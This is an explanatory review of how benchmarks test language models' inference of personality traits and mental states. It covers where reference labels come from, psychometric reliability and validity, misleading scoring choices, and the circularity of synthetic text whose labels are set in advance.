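# Synthetic and crowd-labelled benchmarks of personality and mental-state inference in language models: what their scores can and cannot show

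## What the benchmarks ask and where their answers come from

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce new text on request. Researchers test how well these models can infer people's traits and thoughts, for example whether a model can tell from someone's writing how outgoing that person is, or work out from a story what a character believes. They usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with reference answers that lets anyone score a model and compare it with others.

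Reference answers for arithmetic can be calculated, but those for personality are harder to establish because extraversion, for example, is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute nobody can observe directly. Benchmark designers have to choose a criterion, the reference measurement that stands in for it. The best-known benchmarks use very different criteria, and they do not always measure the same kind of thing.

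### Three tasks under one name

Take a short invented message:

> I told Marta I was staying in tonight, but by nine I was at Leo's, talking to people I'd never met. She thinks I'm home asleep. I ought to feel worse about it.

A trait is a lasting disposition. A researcher who studies traits would give a model this message, probably with many others by the same writer, and ask how extraverted the writer is. One evening among strangers is weak evidence of how someone behaves over years, so the researcher needs to check the model's answer against something outside the text, such as the writer's score on a questionnaire.

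Mental-state inference concerns what someone thinks or feels at one time. One such question is where Marta believes the writer is, and the passage shows that she believes the writer is at home. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others "theory of mind", and questions about false beliefs like Marta's are a classic test of it. Whether the writer feels guilty is also a question about a mental state, but the passage doesn't settle it, because the last sentence could be an honest report of indifference or a guilty person's joke.

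To measure the model's own traits, a researcher gives it questionnaire statements such as "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable", records its ratings, and treats the total as a description of the model. This doesn't require text from a writer. The party message could still be included as context that might shift the ratings, but it would no longer be evidence about any person.

Tests of a model's own personality can look like tests of how well it infers other people's. In *How effective are Large Language Models (LLMs) at inferring people's personality*, Popa, Cola and colleagues had models play the person who wrote a set of Facebook posts and rate 50 questionnaire statements in that role. The output is a completed personality test, but it is meant to measure the Facebook user's personality. An overview table in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large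 Language Models*, by Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), lists several studies that infer people's traits alongside one that gave questionnaires to 18 models to assess the models themselves. A good result on either task is no evidence about the other, since a model that rates itself as agreeable may be very bad at identifying agreeable people.

### The Big Five and a ten-item questionnaire

Most trait benchmarks are based on the Big Five: openness (an appetite for art and ideas), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (outgoingness), agreeableness (care for social harmony) and neuroticism (a tendency to distress). In *Eine kurze Skala zur Messung der fünf Dimensionen der Persönlichkeit*, Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues (2012) trace the scheme to Allport and Odbert, who in 1936 extracted 17,954 words for personality from dictionaries. Cattell reduced these to 35 clusters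 in the 1940s, and Tupes and Christal later found the same five factors across eight samples of people's ratings on the clusters.

A person can fall anywhere along each of the five dimensions. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator instead sorts people into 16 types using four either-or choices, such as introvert or extravert. Most personality psychologists reject it, as Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *PANDORA Talks*, but it is so popular that many people post their results online. Verhoeven, Daelemans and Plank used those posts to collect tweets with Myers-Briggs labels in six languages.

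A Likert item is a statement rated on a graded scale of agreement. *Measuring personality in one minute or less* (Rammstedt and John, 2007) introduced the BFI-10, which shortens a 44-item questionnaire to ten Likert items, two for each trait. Each item begins "I see myself as someone who…" and is rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The two extraversion items are "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable". Agreement with "is reserved" counts against extraversion, so that item is reverse-keyed, meaning the scorer replaces a rating of x with 6 − x before averaging the pair.

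Suppose the writer of the party message marks 2 for "reserved" and 4 for "outgoing". "Reserved" is reverse-keyed, so the 2 becomes a 4, and the extraversion score is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. If the scorer forgets the reversal, the score is 3, the midpoint, and a recluse who marks 5 and 1 gets the same score. Every trait has one reverse-keyed item. The others are "tends to be lazy" for conscientiousness, "is relaxed, handles stress well" for neuroticism, "has few artistic interests" for openness, and "tends to find fault with others" for agreeableness. People who agree with whatever they read mark 5 and 5 and score 3 after the reversal, whereas two positively worded items would have given them the highest possible score.

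The scoring is simple but easy to get wrong. *BFI-10 English Items*, a survey version from the German social-science institute GESIS, reverses the standard response scale, so that 1 means "strongly agree", and puts several items in a different order. Applying the standard key to it by item number would reverse the scores for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Conscientiousness and openness would still be scored correctly, but only because the two items for each trait have swapped places, which happens to cancel the effect of the reversed scale.

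Two items on a five-point scale give only nine possible scores per trait. How precisely such a score places a person on that trait depends on its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not random measurement error.

### Four sources of reference answers

A first-party label comes from the person who wrote or spoke the text. If the writer of the party message fills in the BFI-10, the result reflects at least how they describe themselves, but it reflects the trait only as far as that description is accurate. Even an accurate label may describe a trait that doesn't show in the text, for example when an extravert posts only recipes.

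Third-party labels come from people who see only the text. To build the GoEmotions dataset, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) showed each of some 58,000 Reddit comments to three raters, and added two more when the first three had no label in common. They asked raters to mark the emotions "expressed by the writer", but did not show them the author's name or the forum where the comment appeared. The labels therefore record how a comment strikes a reader with no other information, which may differ from what the writer felt, since a writer can express gratitude without feeling it.

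Some benchmark makers choose the answer, or design label, first and then have text written to fit it. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) built the BigToM benchmark from a template with slots for a character's wish, action and belief and for an event that changes the situation. GPT-4 filled the slots. In one story a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The researchers then add a sentence in which Noor either sees the swap or does not, and that choice determines what she believes. They made 25 versions of each of 200 filled templates, for a total of 5,000 items.

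A design label describes the planned story, so it is correct for the written story only if the writing follows the plan. Two of the researchers each checked 100 of the BigToM templates and judged that 92% and 96% followed the assigned structure. When a story does follow the plan, the answer about Noor can be worked out from the text by ordinary reasoning, without an outside check. Trait labels don't follow from the text in this way. If someone tells a model to write a message as an extravert would, the label "extravert" describes the instruction, and there is no person whose extraversion it could describe.

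The remaining source is a model judge, a second model that reads the text and supplies the answer. Its label records how that model classifies the text. Gjurković and colleagues found labels of this kind while building PANDORA, a large Reddit dataset. Some users who posted Big Five "results" had not taken a questionnaire but had pasted in the output of services that predict personality from text. The team discarded those scores. If they had kept them, a new model could have done well by reproducing an older program's predictions, without being compared with any answers the person gave.

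### The best-known datasets

| Dataset | Text | Reference answer | Label source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 2,467 stream-of-consciousness texts by psychology students | Big Five questionnaire, cut into high and low | First-party |
| myPersonality (public sample) | About 9,900 Facebook updates by 250 users | 100-item Big Five questionnaire | First-party |
| PAN 2015 | Tweets by 726 users in four languages | BFI-10 | First-party |
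| PANDORA | 17.6 million Reddit comments by 10,288 users | Test results that users posted: Big Five for 1,608, Myers-Briggs for 9,084 | First-party, extracted by researchers |
| Kaggle Myers-Briggs set | Posts from a personality forum | Myers-Briggs type | Probably first-party (members' stated types) |
| GoEmotions | 58,009 Reddit comments | 27 emotions or "neutral" | Third-party |
| Social IQa | 37,588 questions on everyday situations | Crowd worker's answer that other workers confirmed by vote | Third-party vote on the writer's proposal |
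| BigToM | 5,000 items in stories that GPT-4 wrote from templates | Belief or action that the chosen condition implies | Design |
| ToMBench | 2,860 questions on short stories by the researchers | Writer's answer, which colleagues then checked | Design, with a third-party check |

Five of the nine benchmarks use text from social media or forums, and in four of those the labels are self-reports. "Social media" describes where the text came from and should be kept separate from "crowd-labelled", which describes who supplied the answers. PANDORA and GoEmotions both consist of Reddit comments, but each PANDORA label traces back to a test the commenter took, while GoEmotions labels come from strangers who read one comment at a time.

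First-party labels can still be altered before they are used in a benchmark. PANDORA users had reported scores from a dozen different tests, as raw numbers, percentiles or phrases such as "rock-bottom", and the researchers converted everything to percentiles. For 600 of the 1,608 people, they used a trained classifier to guess which test the person had taken. The Essays collection is usually dated 1999, after the paper that introduced it, although Popa and colleagues give 1997 to 2004 as the years of collection. The version they used has only "high" and "low" labels, split at the median. *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* (2023) similarly split the English PAN scores at the mean for each trait. Such splits can give opposite labels to people half a point apart and the same label to people at opposite ends of the upper half.

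Two of the question sets have mixed sources. For Social IQa, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (*SocialIQA*, 2019) paid crowd workers to write a situation, a question and candidate answers, then had other workers choose the right answer and dropped every question without a majority. The answer key therefore records the motive, reaction or next step that most workers thought most likely. Chen, Wu and colleagues (*ToMBench*, 2024) wrote all their stories themselves. A second team member then worked through all the questions a colleague had written, the two discussed and revised any they disagreed on, and a third joined if they still disagreed. Final agreement was 99.4%, but this was measured after discussion, so it doesn't show how often independent readers would have picked the same answer.

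### How to score a model against a label

Three statistics recur in this literature, and each can look good while another looks bad.

Pearson correlation, written r, shows whether people who score high on one measure also score high on the other. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a person's questionnaire score, y is the model's estimate, and the barred letters are averages. If three people score 2, 3 and 4 and the model estimates 3, 4 and 5, both sets differ from their averages by −1, 0 and 1, so r = 2/2 = 1. The correlation is perfect even though every estimate is one point too high.

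Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, regardless of direction, which correlation does not measure. For this model it is a full point. A program that gives everyone a 3 misses by 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. It does better than the model on this measure, even though it cannot tell any two people apart and its correlation is undefined because its estimates never vary. Rangel, Celli and colleagues (2015), in *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015*, scored personality estimates by root mean square error, a related measure that squares the misses before averaging and so gives large ones more weight. They had also rescaled the BFI-10 to run from −0.5 to +0.5. If the rescaling was linear, an error of 0.1 there equals 0.4 on the original five-point scale, so errors from papers that use different scales are not directly comparable.

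Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of categorical labels agree beyond chance. It is calculated as kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the proportion of cases on which the labels agree and c is the proportion expected to agree by chance. For example, two readers sort ten comments into angry and not angry and agree on eight. If each marked five comments as angry, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If each marked only one comment as angry, and they chose different comments, they still agree on eight, but chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is slightly below zero.

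Lopsided labels are common enough to matter when interpreting accuracy scores. *Prompt-based Personality Profiling* (2024) used a split of the English PAN data in which 113 test authors were labelled high on one trait and 10 were labelled low. A program that always answered "high" would be right for 92% of them, with a kappa of zero. In the public myPersonality sample, 71% of users are labelled high in openness. The best openness accuracy that Popa and colleagues report for that sample is 67%, from GPT-4, which is lower than a program would score by answering "high" for every user without reading the posts.

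Kappa can also describe agreement among the people who made the labels. Sap and colleagues report 0.70 for the workers who validated Social IQa. With three options and chance agreement near one third, that corresponds to workers choosing the same answer about four times in five. This measures only agreement among readers, so ten readers could agree that the party message sounds guilty even if the writer felt fine.

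### From one label to another

Suppose a model reproduces the GoEmotions labels almost perfectly, and a company then advertises that the model detects what customers feel. That claim also depends on readers' labels matching writers' feelings, which GoEmotions cannot show because nobody asked the writers what they felt.

Where researchers have compared labels, the labels often agree only loosely. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people respond to samples from nine benchmark tasks, including BigToM and part of ToMBench. On average, 69.7% of responses agreed with the published answer. Some of the disagreement may come from the format, since participants moved sliders, whereas people or models chose an option in the original tasks. Even two self-reports by the same people are not interchangeable. Among the 393 PANDORA users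 with both Myers-Briggs and Big Five results, Myers-Briggs introversion correlated at −0.75 with Big Five extraversion, but the preference for "thinking" over "feeling" correlated at only −0.55 with agreeableness.

Zhu and colleagues paired interviews with the speakers' own BFI-10 scores. This ties the labels more closely to the person, but they are still self-reports. Whether a score against one source of labels supports a claim about another depends on how closely the two sources agree for the same people and texts. As listed in the table, none of the nine datasets pairs a writer's own report with a reader's judgement of the same passage.

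## Measurement error and what a score can prove

Suppose the writer of the party message scores 4 for extraversion on the BFI-10 today and 3 next week. Dispositions rarely change that fast, so most of the difference is probably noise. A model that estimates 4 from the message looks right against today's score and one point too high against next week's. A benchmark result therefore proves less when its criterion, here the BFI-10 score, is noisy.

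### Reliability and what it leaves out

Classical test theory, psychology's standard account of measurement error, treats each observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. A person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test. Revelle's textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* illustrates this with students who each toss a coin and report their age plus one year for heads or minus one year for tails. Each answer is a year off, but a student's average over ten rounds comes close to the real age.

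Because the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the two variances add up:

variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

If the students' real ages have a variance of 3, the coin raises the variance of their answers to 4, so the reliability is 3/4 = 0.75. The answers then correlate with the real ages at √0.75, or about 0.87. If every student also takes off five years, all the answers are badly wrong, but the reliability is still 0.75, because a constant error adds nothing to the variance.

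Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers estimate reliability by measuring more than once and checking the agreement. The errors they detect depend on what they repeat. Internal consistency is the agreement among a questionnaire's items in one sitting. Misreading an item lowers it, but a bad mood that affects every answer does not. Retest reliability is the correlation between two sittings, so a mood that has passed by the second one counts as error. This is appropriate for a trait, but a questionnaire about passing feelings should give different results on different days. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that whether stable scores are encouraging depends on the theory of the attribute. Kappa measures agreement between raters, which shows whether different readers interpret the same text alike.

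Researchers can also rerun the same prompt on a language model. Models normally choose each word partly at random, but at a "temperature" setting of zero they choose the most likely word each time and give nearly the same answer on every run. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. A program that rates extraversion by counting exclamation marks would give a text the same rating every time, even if exclamation marks had nothing to do with extraversion. Averaging more runs cannot remove an error that every run shares. Reruns also use the same text, so they can't measure how much ratings vary between texts by the same writer. If a model rates a writer 4 from the party message and 2 from a complaint to a landlord, its estimate of the person is unreliable, even if it repeats each number on every run.

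### How noise limits a correlation

Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that random error makes correlations look weaker than they are. If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they leave the covariance unchanged but enlarge both standard deviations, which form the denominator of r. The result is the attenuation formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

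Two of the internal-consistency figures for the BFI-10 in the interview data of Zhu and colleagues are 0.43 and 0.69. Even if a model were perfectly repeatable (reliability 1) and its estimates correlated perfectly with the true trait, their correlation with the BFI-10 scores would be only √0.43, about 0.66, at the lower figure and √0.69, about 0.83, at the higher. If the model's estimates varied from text to text, with a reliability of 0.70, the 0.66 ceiling would drop to 0.55.

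Researchers can correct an observed correlation for measurement error in the criterion by dividing it by the square root of the criterion's reliability. A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.46 if the reliability is 0.43, and 0.36 if it is 0.69. A correlation of zero stays at zero. The correction also enlarges sampling error. With 100 people, an observed 0.30 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.47, and dividing by 0.66, the square root of 0.43, widens that to between 0.17 and 0.71. The corrected figure doesn't describe how well the model would do in practice, because it assumes an error-free questionnaire and no such questionnaire exists.

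### Why alpha is a rough guide for two items

Internal-consistency figures are usually values of Cronbach's alpha. For standardised items it depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation with one another, r̄:

alpha = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

*Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives an example of five neuroticism items with an average correlation of 0.46 and an alpha of 0.81. Two items with the same correlation would have an alpha of only 0.63, so a short scale's low alpha is partly due to its length.

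With two items, the average correlation is just the correlation between them, so an alpha of 0.43 means only that they correlate at about 0.27. Alpha equals reliability only if both items reflect the trait equally strongly, and two items don't provide enough data to check that. *The reliability of a two-item scale* (Eisinga, te Grotenhuis and Pelzer, 2012) describes a disagreement over which coefficient to report for two items. *A comparison of reliability coefficients for psychometric tests* (Warrens, 2015) cautions that the standard coefficients, including alpha, may be inappropriate for tests with two parts.

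A low alpha can also overstate the noise. "Is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable" cover somewhat different things, and a person who is quiet at work and loves parties could sincerely agree with both. Alpha counts whatever is specific to one item as error. Johnson (1950) objected that such specific content does not lower a test's correlations with other measures, so using this kind of reliability in Spearman's formula corrects too much. A model might, for instance, pick up a speaker's reserve in particular. The ceilings of 0.66 and 0.83 are therefore estimates that a model could exceed without any mistake in the arithmetic. It could also exceed them if the criterion and the text share an error, for example because people flatter themselves in both.

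A high alpha can also mislead, because a test can be internally consistent without measuring one thing. The same chapter gives a constructed example of a 12-item test with an alpha of 0.84, in which the factor common to all the items accounts for only 54% of the variance in total scores. Most of the remaining variance comes from three narrower clusters of items.

### Agreement between different methods

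Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Rerunning a prompt repeats almost exactly the same method, so agreement between the runs is evidence of reliability.

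A measure has convergent validity if it correlates well with measures of the same trait by other methods, and discriminant validity if it does not correlate too highly with measures of different traits. Campbell and Fiske proposed checking both by measuring several traits with several methods and tabulating all the correlations. In this invented example, people fill in a questionnaire and a model rates them from interviews. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

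| | Questionnaire: extraversion | Questionnaire: agreeableness | Model: extraversion | Model: agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: extraversion | (0.80) | | | |
| Questionnaire: agreeableness | 0.20 | (0.75) | | |
| Model: extraversion | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.98) | |
| Model: agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.70 | (0.98) |

The convergent correlations are modest, at 0.35 for extraversion and 0.28 for agreeableness, and they don't show that the model can tell the two traits apart. Its extraversion rating predicts questionnaire agreeableness (0.30) slightly better than its agreeableness rating does. The model's two ratings also correlate at 0.70, while people's own reports of the two traits correlate at 0.20. Both ratings probably reflect a single general judgement of how pleasant the speaker is. Campbell and Fiske call variation that comes from the method rather than the trait "method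 variance". They also propose a check for studies with at least three traits, which is that the pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever methods produced them.

Many real tests fail these comparisons. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. Each rating correlated with a word-association test of the same quality at only 0.10 to 0.16. Campbell and Fiske also rearranged the results of R. L. Thorndike's 1936 study of social intelligence, in which a subtest on recognising mental states correlated at 0.47 with a vocabulary subtest, but at only 0.23 and 0.31 with two other subtests of social intelligence. Good readers may have done well on it whether or not they understood people. The same worry applies to any benchmark that tests mental-state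 inference through written passages, unless its makers also measure reading ability.

Predictive validity is the correlation between a score and something that happens later. Incremental validity is what the score adds to information already at hand. Suppose a model's extraversion estimates and the length of people's messages each correlate at 0.40 with how many parties those people attend in the following month, and at 0.80 with each other. Message length alone accounts for 16% of the variation in attendance, and adding the model's estimates raises this to only about 18%, so the estimates predict attendance but have little incremental validity over message length.

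### What makes a measurement valid

An employer who wants to predict sales can validate a test largely by correlating its scores with sales figures, because sales are the criterion. No measure can serve as the criterion for a construct such as extraversion in the same way. Cronbach and Meehl describe a researcher who checks a test of rigidity against the ratings of a psychiatrist, who rated an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. The psychiatrist's ratings may be no better than the test. If the two correlate, the researcher can conclude that they share something, but not that either measures rigidity.

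Cronbach and Meehl's alternative was to test an interpretation through its many consequences. They imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. A researcher can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting what it measures. Calling it a measure of anxiety-proneness requires more evidence, such as correlations of 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Negligible correlations with social class and career aims would also help, because they would make it less plausible that the test measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observations a "nomological network". An interpretation can have more or less support, and later results can overturn it.

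Today's trait benchmarks closely resemble an earlier kind of empathy test, in which judges met someone briefly and then predicted that person's questionnaire answers. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how a judge perceived people in general, so they could not count as evidence of skill at reading a particular person's cues. A judge or language model that assumes everyone is fairly agreeable will often be close, because many people describe themselves that way.

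*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Borsboom and colleagues reject the focus on networks and correlations. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age, but measuring feet does not test reading. They want validation research to examine how the attribute affects the score. For a trait benchmark, that means tracing how a person's extraversion affects what they say, and how what they say affects the model's answer. A researcher could, for example, remove every clue to a speaker's age from a transcript and see whether the model's trait estimate changes.

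Borsboom and other colleagues argue in *The end of construct validity* (2009) that if validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measures of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, were valid until the theory collapsed. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) answers part of this argument by separating whether a measure captures its construct from whether the construct is legitimate at all. On that view, the problem with phlogiston measures is that phlogiston is not a legitimate construct. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* also separates testing a measure from evaluating a theory, but recommends giving up nomological networks.

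Part of the dispute is about what traits are. If extraversion is something in people that produces their behaviour, the causal test is the right one. If the word only summarises which behaviours tend to occur together, it is hard to see what could pass that test, and there may be nothing to find beyond a network of correlations. Benchmark makers can use ideas from the causal account without settling what traits are. A model that guesses a writer's age and infers personality from it could correlate quite well with a questionnaire, and only an experiment that changes the text would reveal how the model reached its scores.

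### Scoring choices that mislead

Even with a good criterion, the way researchers convert answers into a score can hide failure or invent success. Many benchmarks split each trait into high and low. If both the questionnaire scores and the model's estimates are roughly normally distributed and researchers split each at its median, the expected share of matching labels is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.40 becomes 63% accuracy, against 50% for coin-tossing. The ceilings of 0.66 and 0.83 become 73% and 81%. With the noisier criterion, then, a model that knew everyone's true trait level would still get more than a quarter of the labels wrong.

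Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested binary labels on a larger scale. They gave GPT-4 and four small open models texts from Essays, myPersonality and PANDORA and asked whether each Big Five trait was present or absent. They gave the models no examples or training on the task (zero-shot prompting) and set the temperature to zero. They tested the open models with both a short prompt and a longer one that described the trait, but tested GPT-4 with only a short one, for 135 experiments in all.

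The labels did not mean the same thing across datasets and prompts. Essays and myPersonality came with binary labels, but the researchers had to choose a cutoff for PANDORA. They rescaled its 1-to-100 scores to the five-point myPersonality scale and set the threshold at the highest myPersonality score that was still labelled "absent". About 51% of the Essays texts count as conscientious, but only 18% of the PANDORA texts do. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer 1 if the trait was high or moderate, although they had deliberately reserved that label in PANDORA for high scorers. In the short prompt for the open models, they asked for a judgement of the text and not the person, because many models refuse to assess people, but the labels come from questionnaires about the person. Some of the answers scored as errors may therefore be reasonable answers to what the prompts asked.

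Among the experiments that did reasonably well on the most commonly reported measures, the highest accuracy was 63.2%, by Llama 3.1 on openness in myPersonality. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 70.4%. It would also have beaten GPT-4's result on the same trait and sample in the study by Popa and colleagues. Llama answered "present" for 82% of the people with that label and 82% of the people without it, so its answers gave essentially no information about which people had the label.

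Di Cursi and colleagues also calculated F1 separately for "present" and "absent". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers of one kind that match the label) and recall (the share of cases with that label that the model finds). Only 13 of the 135 experiments reached 0.5 on both, roughly what coin-tossing would score with evenly balanced labels. The most balanced result was Mistral's on agreeableness in myPersonality, with 60.8% accuracy, compared with 53.6% for always answering "present". With 250 people, the standard error is about three percentage points, and this was the best of many attempts, so luck probably explains some of the lead. The longer prompts mostly shifted answers towards "present". All five models are old, and newer ones may do better, but they would be scored against the same labels.

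Counting near misses as correct inflates accuracy even more. Suppose that of 100 people, 5 score 1 on a trait, 20 score 2, 40 score 3, 25 score 4 and 10 score 5. A program that gives everyone a 3 is exactly right for 40 of them. If researchers accept any answer within one point, it counts as right for 85.

Average error also favours cautious guesses near the mean, as the earlier example of three people showed, and the advantage can be large. If trait scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, guessing the mean for everyone gives a root mean square error of 0.8. A model whose estimates have the same mean and spread as the scores, and correlate with them at 0.40, has an error of 0.8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.40)), or about 0.88. It would need a correlation above 0.5 to beat the constant guess. Shrinking its estimates towards the mean would cut the error to 0.73 without improving the correlation. An error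 figure is therefore hard to interpret without the correlation and the error of a constant guess.

### How benchmark papers argue for validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with such problems. They define construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. This is closer to Cronbach and Meehl's graded notion than to Borsboom's. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published no later than 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

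One reviewer coded each article in full, except for a random sample of 46 that two reviewers coded. Their average agreement was 0.52 on a version of kappa in which every answer is equally likely by chance. This agreement is moderate, so the review's percentages are approximate.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Constructed tasks appeared in 40.7% of the articles, and complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10%. One constructed task is a theory-of-mind test in which models read fictional group conversations and answer questions about what the participants believe. Language models had written at least some of the items in 31.2% of the articles. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% included a human baseline.

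Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed presented evidence of construct validity. They counted generously, since authors could qualify by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Because the review covers only what authors reported, the figure doesn't show how many of the benchmarks are valid. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

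Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, check whether test items have leaked into training data, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify their claim that the benchmark is valid. The second recommendation would have helped with Phi-3, one of the models that Di Cursi and colleagues tested. With the short prompt, Phi-3 gave no usable 0 or 1 for more than 80% of the Essays texts. The researchers reported these failures separately and left them out of the accuracy score, so that score covers only the minority of texts that Phi-3 answered in the right format.

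The review gives a benchmark of established psychometric categories as its example of a phenomenon with clear, widely agreed definitions. Makers of Big Five benchmarks can likewise take their definitions from decades of earlier research, but they still have to show that their texts and labels fit those definitions.

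## Synthetic text whose labels are set in advance

To test a model on real people's personalities, a researcher needs their writing, their questionnaire scores and usually their permission to share both. It is much easier to choose a personality first and have a language model write text to match. Each text then has a design label, which is the personality it was meant to express, but no human writer whose personality could be measured to check that label.

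### How a synthetic item is made

In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) carried out the full procedure, starting from the questionnaire answers of 290 real people.

1. Choose a trait profile. The 290 people had completed the HEXACO-60, a 60-item questionnaire that measures honesty-humility and five traits that broadly resemble the Big Five. Other researchers invent a profile, or simply specify a high or low level of one trait.
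2. Prompt a model to write as that person. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each set of answers into a description of about 1,000 words, beginning "You are someone who…". GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-turn interview, which produced a life story of about 8,000 words.
3. Filter the text. The team searched the stories for sentences that closely copied a questionnaire item and found none. Other researchers also discard text that doesn't seem to fit its label. The recipe for *PSYDIAL* (2024), a set of about 2,900 Korean conversations, ends with filtering and regeneration.
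4. Have another model recover the profile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the story and filled in the 60 items for its narrator. Its trait scores correlated with the people's own at an average of 0.750.

Using a model to filter synthetic text can determine in advance how well that model scores on it. In *P-React* (2024), GPT-3.5 wrote training dialogues to match trait labels and then judged the speaker's personality in each one. The researchers discarded the dialogues where its judgement differed from the label. If GPT-3.5 were tested on the remaining dialogues, it would score close to 100%, however many it had misjudged before the filtering. Any model that tends to agree with GPT-3.5 would benefit too.

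Human checks also change what a score means. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) had language-model agents with invented profiles write 7,823 comments in simulated Reddit threads, then reviewed every comment by hand. They kept only the labels that a reader could infer from the text and that matched the profile, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400 (300 profiles with eight attributes each, such as age and occupation). This is reasonable for a test of how much a text reveals, but the accuracy then applies only to writers who reveal something, and anyone using the model on real people would not know in advance who those writers were.

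*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to mental states. Each simulated user has a record of goals, mood and concerns that changes during the conversation, and a model writes the user's messages from it. The conversations are intended for training assistants, and the paper calls the record's entries "simulator-defined control variables, not measurements of a real user's mental state". A benchmark made this way would test whether a model can reconstruct the record.

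### Why a high score may be circular

If three premises are true, these scores overstate how accurately the tested model would judge real people. The first is that a model writes each text to express its label. The second is that the text therefore shows the label more plainly and uniformly than people's own writing does. The third is that the tested model has learned much the same associations between language and traits as the model that wrote the text.

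The effect could be large. Suppose a model judges extraversion only by how often a text mentions other people. Let extraversion have a standard deviation of 1, let b be the increase in mentions for each one-unit increase in extraversion, and let s be the standard deviation in mentions that comes from everything else, such as topic and mood. The model's judgements then correlate with the trait at

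r = b / √(b² + s²)

If b is 0.5 and s is 1 in people's writing, r is 0.45. If a model that writes text to fit preset labels doubles b and halves s, r rises to 0.89, although the model judging the text has not improved.

Extreme labels make the task even easier. A correlation of 0.40 gives about 63% accuracy when researchers split people at the median, but it would give about 81% if the model only had to label people two standard deviations above or below the mean.

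### Evidence for the premises

Models do not always express the trait level they are assigned. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova told six models that they had a high or low level of a trait, then gave them a 50-item questionnaire. GPT-4o Mini averaged 4.93 out of 5 for extraversion when told its level was high and 1.15 when told it was low. But Claude 3 Haiku averaged 3.39 for agreeableness, above the midpoint, when told its level was low. These models are small and old, and they were answering a questionnaire, not writing stories. If the same thing happens in a story, so that a character labelled disagreeable seems pleasant, a model that reads the text correctly will be marked wrong. Labels set in advance can therefore lower scores as well as raise them.

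When models express a trait, they often make it obvious. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to write labelled training sentences. The paper notes that GPT-4.1 tended to write sentences that clearly showed a trait, whereas real conversations contain many messages like "Okay" and "No". It therefore evaluates its system on 109 more realistic messages, rated by three experts with a background in psychology. Text that seems realistic can still be stereotyped. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants rated AI-generated descriptions of fictional people as more stereotypical than human-written ones, but their realism ratings did not differ significantly.

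Model-written text is also more uniform. The standard deviation of average sentence length across narrators was 7.5% of the mean in the life stories, but larger than the mean in the same people's real conversations. Some of this gap arises because an average over 8,000 words varies less than one over a three-minute conversation.

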